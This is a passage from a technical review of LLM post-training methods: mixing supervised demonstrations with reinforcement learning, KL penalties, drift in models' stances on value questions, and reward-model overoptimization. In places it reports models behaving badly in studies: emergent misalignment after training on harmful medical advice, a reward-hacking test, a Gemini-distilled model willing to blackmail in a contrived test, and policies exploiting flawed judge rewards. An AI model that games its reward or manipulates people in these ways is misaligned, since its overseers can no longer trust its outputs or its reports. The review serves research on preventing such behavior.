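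BRIDGE also tolerated random errors in the reward better than reinforcement learning alone. When Chen and colleagues flipped 20% of the rewards on a 3-billion-parameter model, the score with BRIDGE fell from 36.0 to 32.9, while the score with reinforcement learning alone fell from 32.2 to 13.9. But random errors don't consistently favor any one kind of response, so this is weak evidence about how BRIDGE handles flaws that a policy can learn to exploit.

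**Parallel averaging.** Bansal, Mohri and colleagues (2026), in *RL Excursions during Pre-Training*, compute a supervised update and a reinforcement learning update from the same weights, then average them equally. Each loss has its own optimizer, which scales its steps using a running record of that loss's gradient sizes, so the larger gradient should not automatically dominate. With one demonstration per problem, their 1-billion-parameter model solved more grade-school problems at least once in 32 attempts than with any other recipe they tried. Its success rate on a single attempt was lower than with reinforcement learning or SFT alone.

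Performance outside mathematics is more relevant to keeping existing behavior. On general benchmarks, recipes with a separate SFT stage lost 5 to 8 percentage points, while parallel averaging lost almost nothing. Bansal and colleagues suggest that the simultaneous reinforcement learning keeps the model near its original distribution.

### Anchor samples from the reference

The supervised data can come from the reference model, as in *ARMOR*, rather than from human writers or a stronger model. The researchers ran reinforcement learning on mathematics until accuracy on held-out problems began to fall, then went back to the best checkpoint and used it as both the starting point and the reference for further training. With the usual KL penalty, coefficients from 0.001 to 0.1 only delayed the next decline, and a coefficient of 1 prevented it but also stopped further improvement.

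ARMOR drops the KL penalty. For each prompt, it samples responses from the reference model until it finds a correct one, then adds this "anchor" to the policy's own group of responses. Correct solutions that the policy has stopped producing therefore keep reappearing in training. ARMOR never uses incorrect anchors, because their low reward would push the policy away from the reference model.

A second change affects how far each update can go. PPO-style training limits the ratio between a token's new and old probability, which makes it slow to revive tokens that have become very rare. ARMOR replaces both probabilities in the ratio with mixtures,

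(α · new + (1 − α) · reference) / (α · old + (1 − α) · reference).

If the limit on the ratio is 1 + ε, the new probability can now rise to

(1 + ε) · old + ε · ((1 − α)/α) · reference.

Take ε = 0.2 and α = 0.8, and a token whose probability has fallen from 0.3 under the reference to 0.001. The ordinary limit is 0.0012, while the mixed one is about 0.016. (These settings are only for illustration.)

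Continuing training with ARMOR raised the average on three competition benchmarks from 40.6 to 45.8 for a 7-billion-parameter model and from 45.6 to 54.3 for an 8-billion-parameter model. Anchors alone kept training stable but reached a lower peak. The mixed ratio alone reached a higher peak than the baseline and then declined. Periodically resetting the reference also helped, but for authored behavior, resets would again preserve whatever the policy has drifted into.

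ARMOR keeps anchors that are correct. A developer could adapt this design by sampling anchors from the SFT model and keeping those that show the authored behavior instead. This would supply fresh examples in the model's own wording.

### When the reward filters the demonstrations

In several of these methods, the reward determines which demonstrations count. That makes sense for mathematics, but it can weaken authored behavior that the reward doesn't measure. Suppose a developer puts a demonstrated admission of uncertainty into a group with seven correct answers, where a correct answer gets a reward of 1 and an admission gets 0. The mean reward is 0.875 and the standard deviation is 0.33, so GRPO gives the demonstration a score of −2.6 and makes the admission less likely. If the other seven responses are all wrong, the score is zero, and under this reward an admission's score can never be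 positive.

Prefix sampling has the same weakness, and ARMOR's rule would discard the admission. SRFT would train toward the admission with one term and against it with another. BRIDGE keeps a plain supervised term, but its adapter also favors updates that raise the reward. Parallel averaging and the plain sum suit authored behavior better than the other designs above because they use every demonstration regardless of the reward.

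A policy that starts from the SFT model already fits the demonstrations, so the supervised gradient is small at first and grows only as the policy drifts. The 30-fold imbalance came from training a base model to imitate long solutions from another source, so a developer who only wants to preserve existing behavior should see a smaller imbalance.

Even the gains in mathematics are in doubt. Limozin, Durech and colleagues (2026), in *SFT-then-RL Outperforms Mixed-Policy Methods for LLM Reasoning*, traced many of them to faulty baselines. A bug in the DeepSpeed training library dropped all but the first part of a batch's gradient when trainers split the batch and kept the optimizer in CPU memory. A second bug, in the OpenRLHF library, weighted tokens incorrectly when responses differed in length. Fixing both raised an SFT baseline from 48.3 to 54.0. The SFT baseline for SRFT was instead weakened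 by poorly chosen training settings.

The table compares the corrected pipeline with published results on the same 7-billion-parameter model. SRFT's average here is lower than the 59.1% above because it includes a sixth, harder mathematics benchmark.

| Method | Mathematics, six benchmarks | Science and general knowledge, three benchmarks |
|---|---|---|
| SFT, corrected | 52.2 | 52.4 |
| SFT then reinforcement learning, corrected | 57.0 | 59.9 |
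| SRFT | 53.2 | 62.5 |
| Prefix sampling | 51.8 | 58.4 |

On an 8-billion-parameter Llama model, the corrected pipeline scored 43.7 and the best mixed method scored 21.5. This removes much of the reason to prefer a hybrid for accuracy alone. However, Limozin and colleagues did not test BRIDGE, parallel averaging or ARMOR, so the value of those methods is still unsettled.

Almost all of these experiments measure reasoning or general knowledge, not whether a model keeps its tone, refusals or answers to value questions. The case for mixing in demonstrations to preserve these behaviors rests mainly on how the method works, and on a few experiments of a different kind.

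### A KL penalty on alignment data

The most relevant of these is *Selective Generalization* (Azarbal, Clarke and colleagues, 2025), which compared seven ways of teaching a model something narrow without changing its behavior elsewhere. All the training was supervised fine-tuning or DPO, with no reinforcement learning.

In the first test, they trained an 8-billion-parameter Qwen model on harmful medical advice. Such training tends to make a model behave badly on unrelated subjects too, an effect called emergent misalignment. They wanted the model to give bad advice only on medical questions, as a stand-in for any behavior that suits only one context. To protect its behavior on other subjects, they had about 300 examples of helpful, honest and harmless responses.

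Adding these examples to the training data did not help, and conduct outside medicine became slightly worse. Giving them more weight improved conduct, but the model then learned less of the medical task. A KL penalty toward the original model, computed on the same examples, gave a better tradeoff, as did DPO with pairs of good and bad responses. The other methods were matching the original model's internal representations, two techniques that restrict changes to a model's weights, and gradient projection, which removes the part of each update that lies along the gradient of the alignment data.

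The second test used a 2-billion-parameter Gemma model and problems about greatest common divisors. In the training data, every answer a user proposed was right, and the assistant confirmed it. The model got better at arithmetic but also began to confirm wrong answers. The alignment data showed an assistant correcting mistakes about capital cities. Gradient projection performed best in this test, and the KL penalty and matched representations were also promising, but results varied widely across the six training seeds.

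A KL penalty can learn more about the original model's behavior from the same 300 examples than imitation does, because it can compare the two models' probabilities for every possible next token. Imitation only raises the probability of the one written token at each position, which a model can achieve by memorizing the text. In the discussion below the post, one of the researchers gives a similar explanation and adds that the responses came from other sources and were sometimes good only by comparison with a worse alternative. Imitation trains the model to copy such faults, while the penalty uses the text only to compare the models. The researcher agreed that the test was worth repeating with responses sampled from the original model. Until someone does that, poor examples remain a possible explanation for part of the gap.

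The ranking will probably carry over to reinforcement learning when the alignment set is small, since either term can be added to any main loss and the model could still memorize a few hundred examples, but the size of the effect may differ. Fu and colleagues found that SFT shifts probabilities throughout a response while reinforcement learning changes a small subset of tokens, so there may be less damage to prevent. But training on a reward can keep pushing the model toward a new exploit for thousands of steps, which training on a fixed dataset can't do. The result also provides little evidence about a developer with 10,000 careful and varied demonstrations.

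Unlike the standard penalty, a penalty on fixed texts can cover any subject and requires no sampling, only a pass of both models over the text. A developer can use both penalties together.

Mixing in supervised data is still limited by what the data covers. In the arithmetic test, only alignment data about greatest common divisors prevented false confirmations on that subject; examples about capital cities did not. Demonstrations of even-handedness on taxation may likewise do little for even-handedness on immigration.

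### Choosing the settings

Published values of the mixing weight γ transfer between projects even less well than values of β. They range from 27.8 in InstructGPT to 0.001 in a variant that Huang and colleagues tested, because projects scale and average their losses differently. The relative size of the demonstration and reward gradients is a better guide. Based on Huang and colleagues' figures, a γ of about 0.03 would have made the two contributions equal in the first 25 steps. By steps 100 to 200, the ratio of the demonstration gradient to the reward gradient had halved, so the same γ would have given the demonstrations half as much influence as the reward.

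When training starts from the SFT model, measuring the gradients at step zero will mislead the developer, because the policy has not yet drifted from that model. The developer can instead run a hundred steps without the supervised term, measure both gradients, and try values of γ that make the supervised gradient a tenth of the size of the reinforcement learning gradient, a third of its size, and equal to it. The developer should choose among these values by the same rule as for β, setting a minimum level of adherence to the authored behavior in advance.

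**Share of each batch.** If the code averages the supervised loss over examples, adding more makes the gradient less noisy but not stronger. If the code sums the loss, doubling the examples also doubles the effective γ. One demonstration for every eight policy responses is a reasonable start, close to the proportion in prefix sampling and ARMOR. With 64 demonstrations for a batch of 512 responses, a behavior that appears in 5% of the demonstrations will turn up in about 96% of updates, compared with about a third if each update has only eight demonstrations. Rare but important behaviors may need oversampling.

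**Fresh or repeated demonstrations.** At 64 per update, a 500-step run uses 32,000 demonstrations, which is about two and a half passes through a set of 13,000 but more than a hundred through a set of 300. A few repeats are not necessarily harmful. Ouyang and colleagues trained their SFT models for 16 passes, and human ratings improved with more training even though the loss on held-out demonstrations began to rise after one. A hundred passes is riskier. With a very small set, the developer should instead use it for a KL penalty or sample new responses from the SFT model. Sampled responses are easy to produce but repeat the SFT model's mistakes, so the developer should check them for more than the one authored behavior.

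A widening gap between the loss on training demonstrations and the loss on held-out ones is an early sign of **memorized wording**. Others are long runs of words copied from the demonstrations, and authored behavior that appears on familiar prompts but not on paraphrases of them. Response length can be another sign. When Huang and colleagues updated on 80% of the tokens in each opening, the policy quickly took on the length of the demonstrations without solving more problems. The remedies are more varied demonstrations, a smaller γ or a switch to the KL penalty.

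**Conflicting gradients.** The trainer can log the cosine of the angle between the reinforcement learning and supervised gradients, which is negative when a small gradient step that improves one loss worsens the other. A few negative values mean little. If the cosine stays negative while reward and supervised loss both stop improving, the two terms are canceling each other out. Separate optimizers help when the problem is a difference in gradient scale, and gradient projection may help when the objectives themselves are compatible.

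Neither helps when the reward and the demonstrations conflict over the same behavior. If the reward favors guessing and the demonstrations show the model admitting uncertainty, γ only adjusts the balance between the two, and the developer has to change the reward.

Training on the demonstrations after reinforcement learning is a poor way to avoid the conflict. When Fu and colleagues ran SFT on a model after reinforcement learning, its average mathematics score fell from 49.4 to 37.4, and adding a KL constraint recovered less than a point. Short demonstrations of conduct might do less damage than the long solutions used in that study, but the developer would need to measure the rewarded skill again.

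## Where the policy ends up on value questions

Developers rarely reward a model for its position on immigration or the death penalty, but the model still has to respond when a user asks. Its demonstrations teach it some mix of supporting, opposing and neutral answers, whether or not the writers intended one. Later training on a reward can preserve that mix, shift it or reduce it to a single answer. *Value Drifts* (Bhatia, Nayak and colleagues, 2025) tracked the stances of Llama 3 and Qwen 3 models through SFT and then through three kinds of preference training.

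### Measuring stances

The questions come from PRISM, a collection of 8,100 prompts by people in 75 countries. The researchers removed the purely factual prompts and kept 50 value questions on each of 11 topics, including abortion, immigration, climate action and religion. At each checkpoint, the model answers all 550 questions five times. GPT-4o then estimates how likely each answer is to support, oppose or stay neutral on the topic, and the researchers average these estimates by topic. Value drift is the change in one of these averages between two checkpoints. Two of the researchers checked 100 classifications and agreed with 92% of them. Gemini 2.5 Pro chose the same label as GPT-4o in 93% of 25,000 cases.

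This measure misses some changes that matter for authored behavior. It counts both refusals and balanced discussions as neutral, so a model could switch from one to the other without measured drift. Opposite changes on different questions within a topic also cancel out. With 250 answers per topic, a change of two or three points may be noise. The labels on racism seem unreliable, because using DPO to train one model to prefer "supporting" responses lowered its share of supporting answers by 7 points. GPT-4o may sometimes have labeled support for fighting racism as support for the topic.

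### SFT sets the stances

Bhatia and colleagues fine-tuned four base models, with 3 to 8 billion parameters, on two popular datasets. WildChat contains real conversations between users and a chatbot. Alpaca contains instructions and responses that an OpenAI model generated from 175 human-written examples.

On immigration, SFT on WildChat raised the 3-billion-parameter Llama model's share of neutral answers by 38 percentage points, mostly in the first tenth of training. SFT on Alpaca raised the neutral share by only 1 point and the supportive share by 15. These changes match the training data. Among the examples closest to the value questions, 72% in WildChat were neutral and 67% in Alpaca were supportive. Of 500 neutral WildChat examples the researchers examined, 62% were refusals and 38% were balanced discussions. The refusals probably come from GPT-3.5, which wrote many of the responses.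 A developer who uses a WildChat-trained model as the reference therefore also preserves another company's refusals.

The researchers then trained the SFT models on UltraFeedback and HH-RLHF, two standard datasets of preferred and rejected responses. They used PPO with a KL coefficient of 0.05, DPO, and SimPO, a relative of DPO that has no reference model and only requires the preferred response to score higher than the rejected one by a fixed margin. They describe the drift as minimal. Most changes were much smaller than those from SFT, but some would matter to a developer who wanted neutrality. With UltraFeedback, PPO raised support for climate action by 20 points and SimPO raised it by 27, mostly by replacing neutral answers.

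The policy's values seem to stay stable mainly because of the preference data. In most pairs, the preferred and rejected responses take nearly the same stance and differ in length, tone or style. A reward learned from such pairs depends little on stance, so optimizing it would change the policy's stance little even without the penalty. Stable values after ordinary preference training are therefore weak evidence that the penalty protects them.

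### Preference pairs that differ in values

For a harder test, Bhatia and colleagues had a 72-billion-parameter Qwen model answer 9,453 prompts twice, once supporting a value and once opposing it. They made two versions of the dataset, one with the supporting responses marked as preferred and one with the opposing responses marked as preferred.

On immigration, when the data favored support, PPO left the WildChat-trained Llama model's share of supporting answers unchanged, while DPO raised it by 53 points and SimPO by 15. When the data favored opposition, PPO lowered the supporting share by 2 points, while DPO raised the opposing share by 46 points and SimPO by 2.

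Bhatia and colleagues attribute PPO's stability to the KL penalty. To test this, they varied the coefficient for the same Llama model on three topics. A large β kept the stances close to those of the SFT model, and a smaller one allowed more drift. This is direct evidence that the coefficient affects expressed values, although the model they used hardly moved at the default setting.

The comparison between algorithms is harder to interpret. DPO used a learning rate 20 times that of the other two methods, which could explain much of its larger effect. SimPO drifted little on several topics without any reference model, so small drift alone does not show that a penalty limited it. The researchers also say that DPO moves a model only partway toward a stance that conflicts with SFT. The immigration results fit that description, but on abortion DPO raised the WildChat-trained Llama model's share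 of opposing answers by 90 points.

The researchers write that a smaller β in DPO keeps the model closer to the reference, which is the opposite of what the usual derivation implies. β multiplies the change in the log odds between the preferred and rejected responses, relative to the reference. To fit a preference that holds 90% of the time, this product has to reach ln 9, or about 2.2. The log odds must change by 22 nats when β is 0.1 but by only 4.4 when β is 0.5, so a larger β keeps the fitted model closer to the reference, as in PPO. The opposite pattern could appear early in a run, because DPO's first gradients are proportional to β. However, the researchers used the Adam optimizer, which rescales gradients and would remove most of that effect.

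### The same coefficient with two references

The appendix tables contain a result that the main text does not discuss. The table below shows the average change in the share of opposing answers across all 11 topics after training on data that favored opposition. PPO used β = 0.05 throughout.

| Starting checkpoint and reference | PPO | DPO | SimPO |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3B, SFT on WildChat | +5 points | +49 points | +1 point |
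| Qwen 4B, SFT on WildChat | +1 point | +23 points | 0 points |
| Llama 3B, SFT on Alpaca | +36 points | +27 points | +2 points |

PPO hardly moved the WildChat-trained models, but it moved the Alpaca-trained model further than DPO did. On immigration, PPO lowered the supporting share by 2 points for the WildChat-trained Llama model and by 35 points for the Alpaca-trained model. PPO therefore largely preserved the values learned in SFT for only some of the SFT models. DPO moved the Alpaca-trained model less than it moved the WildChat-trained Llama model, so the Alpaca-trained model was not simply easier to move.

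One possible explanation is that the Alpaca-trained model already gave more opposing answers, which PPO could then reinforce. The tables do not give starting shares, but each must be at least as large as the biggest drop from it. In the runs that favored support, the opposing share on immigration fell by up to 13 points for the Alpaca-trained model and up to 3 points for the WildChat-trained one. If the starting shares were close to those figures, PPO raised opposing answers from about 13% to 50% in the first model and from about 3% to 11% in the second. The odds of an opposing answer then rose sevenfold and fourfold, so the reward's effect on the two models was more similar than the changes in share suggest. On abortion, the same calculation gives a fivefold increase and a 1.3-fold one, so starting shares cannot be the whole explanation.

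The small changes in the WildChat-trained models probably do not show where the models would have settled under the KL penalty. If the reward model scored opposing answers 1 point above supporting ones, the best policy at β = 0.05 would multiply the reference model's odds of opposing rather than supporting by e²⁰, or about 500 million. Either the reward model scored the two stances about equally in the policy's own answers, or the run of about 890 updates ended far from its optimum. In the second case, longer training could remove stances that seemed to be preserved.

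The reward model's training pairs were written to contain only supporting and opposing answers, so it may also have had no clear basis for scoring neutral ones. PPO would then change a mostly neutral policy very little. But this can't fully explain the result either. DPO cut the WildChat-trained Llama model's support for climate action by 40 points, so the model must have supported it in at least 40% of its answers beforehand, and PPO removed only 5 points of that support.

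The comparison shows that a KL coefficient that appears to protect values with one SFT model may fail with another. It doesn't show how much of the difference comes from the reference, because each SFT model was also the starting checkpoint, and the two had received different amounts of SFT (about 6,000 updates on WildChat and 1,100 on Alpaca). A clearer experiment would train all four combinations of starting checkpoint and reference. If the reference matters most, a policy that starts from the Alpaca-trained model with the WildChat-trained model as its reference should become more neutral.

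The appendix also appears to contain an error. All 198 drift magnitudes are identical in its tables for the Alpaca-trained Llama and Qwen models, although the drift times (how quickly each change happened) differ. Two models would almost certainly not match this exactly, so one table probably repeats the other's numbers. The large drift may therefore belong to Qwen rather than Llama. In that case, the contrast with WildChat would remain, because the WildChat-trained Qwen model moved even less than the WildChat-trained Llama model. However, the evidence would come from only one Alpaca-trained model instead of two.

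### Gemini with and without later training

A finding from a much larger model family also suggests that SFT determines much of a model's later conduct. Google DeepMind's *SFT Drives Gemini's Safety Properties* (2026) compares versions of Gemini 3.1 Pro and Gemini 3 Flash that had only pretraining and the usual Gemini SFT with the production models, which also went through later stages such as reinforcement learning.

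The SFT-only and production models scored similarly on all the tests, which covered choices in ethical dilemmas, unsafe responses to harmful requests, and refusals of harmless ones. In a reward hacking test, the models had to speed up an algorithm timed by a file they could not edit, and a language model judged whether they had cheated. The researchers also searched the models' responses to 50,000 anonymized user prompts for unwanted behavior, but they warn that many of the flagged cases were probably false alarms.

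The post does not mention a KL penalty, so the similarity has several possible explanations. A penalty may have kept the production models near the SFT model. The rewards may have had little bearing on the tested behaviors, as with ordinary preference data in the experiments by Bhatia and colleagues. Or reinforcement learning may have strengthened what SFT had already taught. The researchers also caution that the finding may not apply to other model families or later versions of Gemini.

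One commenter on the post suggested that Google's reinforcement learning for safety might be ineffective, in which case other developers could see larger changes. The commenter added that the dilemma tests might miss the properties that reinforcement learning affects. Another asked how much SFT had added to what pretraining already provided, which can't be determined by comparing SFT-only and production models. Others asked whether the SFT data and settings matched those used for the production models, and what counted as SFT, since training a model to imitate its own responses to a special system prompt uses the same loss as SFT on human-written demonstrations.

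Demonstrations used for SFT can carry the effects of earlier reinforcement learning. In a June 2026 follow-up, Google DeepMind trained the base version of Gemini 3 Flash on 10,000 prompts from the open Olmo project, changing only which model wrote the responses. With responses from Gemini 3.1 Pro, the trained model often doubted that the year was 2026 and was willing to blackmail in a contrived test. With Olmo's original responses, which came from other models, both traits largely disappeared. If a teacher model acquires a trait through reinforcement learning, SFT on its responses may pass that trait on to the reference.

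Removing suspect examples did little to prevent this. The researchers found 734 prompts where at least one of the two responses mentioned a date. Replacing the Gemini responses to those prompts with Olmo's eliminated the confusion about dates, but deleting the prompts had almost no effect. They saw the same pattern for blackmail with 540 prompts that involved role-play. A developer who finds an unwanted stance in the demonstrations should therefore write better responses to those prompts instead of deleting the prompts.

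Demonstrations can also establish new traits fairly robustly. Google DeepMind's *synthetic document finetuning for instilling positive traits* describes training Gemini 3 Flash on documents about Gemini having certain traits, then on synthetic conversations in which Gemini shows them. The conversations instilled traits that persisted in situations unlike the training data.

### How minority answers disappear

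A policy can keep the majority stance from its demonstrations and still lose the others. Suppose the demonstrations present two defensible answers to a question equally often. If raters lean slightly toward one, reward training can make the other very rare, even though the raters did not consider it bad.

Slocum, Parker-Sartori and Hadfield-Menell (2025), in *Diverse Preference Learning for Capabilities and Alignment*, derive how strong this effect is. Standard reward models assume that if a share p of raters prefer one response to another, the gap between their rewards is ln(p/(1 − p)). By the odds formula for the best policy, KL-penalized training then multiplies the reference's odds between the two responses by

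(p/(1 − p))^(1/β).

The formula uses the raters' odds unchanged when β = 1 and raises them to the tenth power when β = 0.1. The table gives the majority answer's share under the best policy when the reference model assigns both answers equal probability.

| Raters who prefer the majority answer | β = 1 | β = 0.5 | β = 0.1 | β = 0.05 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 55% | 55% | 60% | 88% | 98% |
| 60% | 60% | 69% | 98% | 99.97% |
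| 80% | 80% | 94% | 99.9999% | almost 100% |

Slocum and colleagues note that developers typically choose KL coefficients between 0.01 and 0.1. At β = 0.05, the setting Bhatia and colleagues used, an answer preferred by even 52% of raters would get an 83% share. So preference pairs that differ only slightly in values don't guarantee stable stances in a run that approaches its optimum.

The reference can suppress answers too. Xiao, Li and colleagues (2024), in *On the Algorithmic Bias of Aligning Large Language Models with RLHF*, analyze the case in which β is 1, so that training does not exaggerate the raters' preferences. If 80% of raters prefer answer A to the only alternative, but the reference gives A only 10% of the time, the best policy gives A about 31% of the time. Xiao and colleagues call the reference's influence a bias because they want the policy's answers to match the raters'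 preferences. When the reference almost never gives one of the answers, the policy almost never does either, which they call preference collapse. Replacing KL with another measure from the same family, the f-divergences, does not remove the bias.

To see how often the reference is this lopsided, they sampled pairs of responses to the same prompt from Llama-2-7B and OPT-1.3B and compared the probabilities within each pair. The reference usually gave one response nearly all of the pair's combined probability, while the reward model's preferences were spread more evenly. They suggest response length as a likely cause, since each added token multiplies a response's probability by a number below 1.

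This is weaker evidence about values than it may appear, because a stance can be worded in thousands of ways. A long supporting answer may be far less likely than a short opposing one even if the model supports and opposes equally often. The relevant measure is the total probability of each stance across all its wordings. *All Work And No Play Makes Jack a Dull Boy* derives the same exponential formula for groups of responses, and it applies to stances if all responses expressing the same stance get the same reward. If two stances start out equally likely, a reward gap of 0.23 at β = 0.05 raises the higher-reward one to 99%.

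Slocum and colleagues blame the KL penalty for this loss of variety, while *Expected Return Causes Outcome-Level Mode Collapse in Reinforcement Learning* (2026) blames the goal of maximizing average reward, which the penalty only counteracts. The second account is more convincing when raters' preferences become exaggerated, because Xiao and colleagues prove that without a penalty, the best policy gives only the highest-reward answer, even if raters split 51 to 49. A larger penalty coefficient reduces this exaggeration, but it can't restore an answer that the demonstrations left out.

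*Adversarial Training for Process Reward Models* (2025) proves that a KL penalty prevents collapse, but only in the sense that every response to which the reference gives some probability keeps a nonzero probability. An answer that appears once in a million responses meets that condition, but no user is likely to see it.

In *KL-Regularized Reinforcement Learning for Generative Modelling Is Designed to Mode Collapse*, GX-Chen, Prakash and colleagues (2026) repeat their argument that the target itself usually lacks variety, whichever direction of KL the penalty uses, so a better optimizer would only bring the policy closer to that target. *Binary Rewards and Reinforcement Learning* offers more hope for changing the divergence, but it proposes that the developer first choose a varied target and then train the policy to cover it, rather than change how the penalty compares the policy with the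 reference.

Some loss of variety may be acceptable. Slocum and colleagues note that raters of the HH-RLHF data disagree 37% of the time, and that much of this disagreement may be error. Where it is, favoring the majority averages out the mistakes. This is useful for factual questions with one right answer, but hard to justify for value questions on which people really disagree.

### Whose proportions to keep

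Slocum and colleagues propose splitting the KL penalty in two. The usual penalty, −β · KL(policy || reference), equals β times the policy's entropy minus β times its cross-entropy with the reference. The entropy term rewards variety, and the cross-entropy term penalizes responses that the reference finds unlikely. Their method, Soft Preference Learning, gives entropy its own weight α, so that the best policy is proportional to

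q(y)^(β/α) · exp(r(y)/α),

where q is the reference. Setting α equal to β gives the usual result. A larger α reduces the effect of both the reward and the reference.

They tested a DPO-based version of Soft Preference Learning with a 7-billion-parameter Mistral model. The model gave 32 responses to each of 60 statements from the Political Compass, an online test of political views, and GPT-4o-mini rated how strongly each response agreed. With α twice as large as β, the ratings varied more than under ordinary DPO. Sampling from the DPO model at a higher temperature increased the variation by a similar amount, but the text often broke down into stray words and symbols. GPT-4o-mini still rated one such response as strong agreement, so some of the measured variation at high temperature may be noise. Soft Preference Learning produced more coherent text, though its quality also declined at high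 α.

This method weakens the protection that a demonstration-trained reference offers. If two equally rewarded responses have odds of 9 to 1 in the reference, doubling α relative to β reduces the policy's odds to 3 to 1. It can also make unwanted responses more common. In the earlier three-response example, the best policy at β = 0.5 gives the authored response 85% of the time, the acceptable alternative 9% and the exploit 5%. Raising α to 1 while keeping β at 0.5 lowers the authored response to 63% and raises the alternative to 21% and the exploit to 16%.

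Xiao and colleagues go further and replace the KL penalty with an entropy bonus. The best policy then matches the reward model's preferences exactly and no longer depends on the reference model. In practice, this damaged the language of OPT-1.3B. Its perplexity, which is usually low for fluent text, reached 2,344, compared with about 7 under the usual penalty. They fixed this by keeping the KL penalty for responses that are very unlikely under the reference model. With that change, the mismatch between the policy's preferences and the reward model's fell from 2.23 to 1.57 nats for Llama-2-7B and from 1.16 to 0.68 for OPT-1.3B.

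In a third approach, GX-Chen and colleagues give rarer responses a bonus, which makes all responses above a quality threshold equally likely under the best policy.

These methods give very different results on a value question. Suppose the reference model gives one defensible answer 70% of the time and a second the other 30%, while 60% of raters prefer the first. The table shows how often the best policy gives the first answer when β = 0.1, treating each answer as a single response.

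| Method | First answer's share |
|---|---|
| Usual KL penalty | 99.3% |
| Soft Preference Learning, α = 0.2 | 92% |
| Soft Preference Learning, α = 1 | 62% |
| Entropy bonus in place of the penalty | 60% |
| Equal shares for all good answers | 50% |
| Usual KL penalty, same reward for both answers | 70% |

Only the last method keeps the authored proportions. The entropy bonus gives the raters' proportions, and the threshold method follows neither. The usual penalty keeps the reference's odds between equally rewarded answers, so a developer who deliberately wrote a mix of stances can preserve that mix by giving every acceptable answer to a value question the same reward. Under GRPO, the penalty is then the only term that directly trains the policy on those prompts.

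Equal rewards prevent the reward from improving the clarity or accuracy of those answers. The developer could instead score these qualities with a rubric that ignores stance, then compare the average scores of supporting, opposing and neutral answers. At β = 0.05, a reward difference of 0.05 between two stances multiplies the odds of the higher-scoring one relative to the other by e, or about 2.7. Even with equal rewards, a real run may not keep the proportions, as GX-Chen and colleagues found with the answers "1" and "2", so the developer still has to sample the trained model's answers and count the stances.

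## How far the penalty limits reward exploitation

Many developers use a KL penalty to limit reward exploitation. A reward model is most accurate on responses like those in its training data, so its scores should be more reliable while the policy stays near the reference. A strong enough penalty reduces exploitation, but it often reduces useful learning too. It is harder to tell whether a penalized run produces a better policy than an unpenalized run stopped earlier.

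### The rise and fall of gold reward

The classic experiment is in *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization* (Gao, Schulman and Hilton, 2022). Human ratings are too expensive to collect throughout a training run, so a 6-billion-parameter reward model from the InstructGPT project replaced the human raters. This gold model labeled 100,000 pairs of responses, and proxy reward models with 3 million to 3 billion parameters were trained on the labels. A 1.2-billion-parameter policy, already fine-tuned on InstructGPT's demonstrations, was then trained against one of the proxies with PPO. The researchers could score the policy's responses with the gold model at any point and measure how far the proxy's scores had diverged from the gold scores.

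The proxy reward kept rising, while the gold reward rose and then fell. If d is the square root of the KL divergence from the starting policy, the gain in gold reward closely followed

gain = d · (a − b · ln d),

where a and b are constants fitted to the results. (Here b is unrelated to the KL coefficient, which was zero in these runs.) The gain peaks at d = exp(a/b − 1) and returns to zero at exp(a/b), which is e times as far from the start. In terms of KL, the whole gain is gone at about 7.4 times the KL of the peak. Without a penalty, KL grew roughly with the square of the number of training steps, so d grew roughly in proportion to the steps. If the gold reward peaked at step 1,000, the policy would therefore be back to its original quality by about step 2,700.

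Larger proxies had a smaller b, which made the peak higher and moved it to a higher KL. More preference data also helped, although *Revisiting scaling laws for reward optimization* (2026) points out that Gao and colleagues found no explicit law for the amount of data. A 6-billion-parameter policy gained less from training than the smaller one but peaked at almost the same KL. The KL at which over-optimization began therefore seems to have depended more on the reward model than on policy size.

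*Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization in Direct Alignment Algorithms* (2024) reports that the same formula fits DPO and related methods, with GPT-4's judgments as the gold score. The decline therefore still occurs even though DPO has no separate reward model and its loss has a built-in KL penalty.

### A better policy or an earlier stop

Gao and colleagues then repeated the training with several KL coefficients. Once the policy had moved a given KL distance, the gold reward was about the same with or without a penalty. The researchers likened the penalty's effect to stopping an unpenalized run early. The penalty raised the proxy reward at a given KL, but this only widened the gap between proxy and gold reward, so they left the penalty out of their other experiments.

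The formula for the best policy helps explain this result. A policy that maximizes the penalized objective has the highest proxy reward possible at its KL, but the formula guarantees nothing about gold reward. Suppose the reference gives an ordinary response 90% of the time, a better one 9.9% of the time and an exploit 0.1% of the time. The proxy scores them 1, 2 and 3, while their true values are 1, 2 and 0. The best policies are then as follows:

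| β | Better response | Exploit | Proxy reward | Gold reward | KL (nats) |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Reference | 9.9% | 0.1% | 1.10 | 1.10 | 0 |
| 1 | 23% | 0.6% | 1.24 | 1.22 | 0.08 |
| 0.5 | 43% | 3% | 1.50 | 1.40 | 0.47 |
| 0.4 | 53% | 7% | 1.67 | 1.47 | 0.85 |
| 0.3 | 62% | 18% | 1.97 | 1.45 | 1.75 |
| 0.2 | 39% | 59% | 2.56 | 0.81 | 4.2 |
| 0.1 | 0.4% | 99.6% | 3.00 | 0.01 | 6.9 |

As β falls, the better response first becomes more common, and then the exploit replaces it. A developer who sees only the proxy reward can't tell that 0.4 is the best value in the table, because the proxy reward rises in every row.

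Gao and colleagues warn that the early-stopping result could be particularly sensitive to training settings. PPO also limits how far each update moves from a recent policy, which slows the growth of KL. Gao and colleagues could not explain why this indirect limit seemed to cause less over-optimization than an explicit penalty.

More importantly for authored behavior, the experiment measured quality only by gold reward. Two policies with the same KL and gold reward can still differ in tone, in what they refuse, or in how readily they admit failure. A penalty counteracts drift in such behavior throughout training, whereas stopping early only limits how long the behavior can drift. Feng and colleagues found that a penalty made admissions of failure much more consistent between runs. A penalty can therefore be worthwhile even if it doesn't improve the gold reward at a given KL.

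### Sweeps under flawed rewards

More recent experiments have used language models as judges. *Examining Reasoning LLMs-as-Judges in Non-Verifiable LLM Post-Training* (Liu, Yu and colleagues, 2026) used a large open model, gpt-oss-120b, as the gold judge and fine-tuned smaller Qwen3 models to predict its scores from 0 to 9. Some of the smaller judges gave a score immediately, while others reasoned in writing first. Most policies trained against the non-reasoning judges eventually got the top score from their training judge, but their gold scores fell. With larger judges, the decline came later and gold scores usually peaked higher.

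The researchers then trained an 8-billion-parameter Llama model against the largest non-reasoning judge, which had 14 billion parameters, using KL coefficients of 0, 0.001, 0.01, 0.05 and 0.1. The Llama model exploited the judge in much the same way at every setting.

A coefficient well above 0.1 might still have prevented the exploitation, though perhaps only by preventing most of the learning. The experiment used GRPO, whose penalty can weaken as more responses approach the top score.

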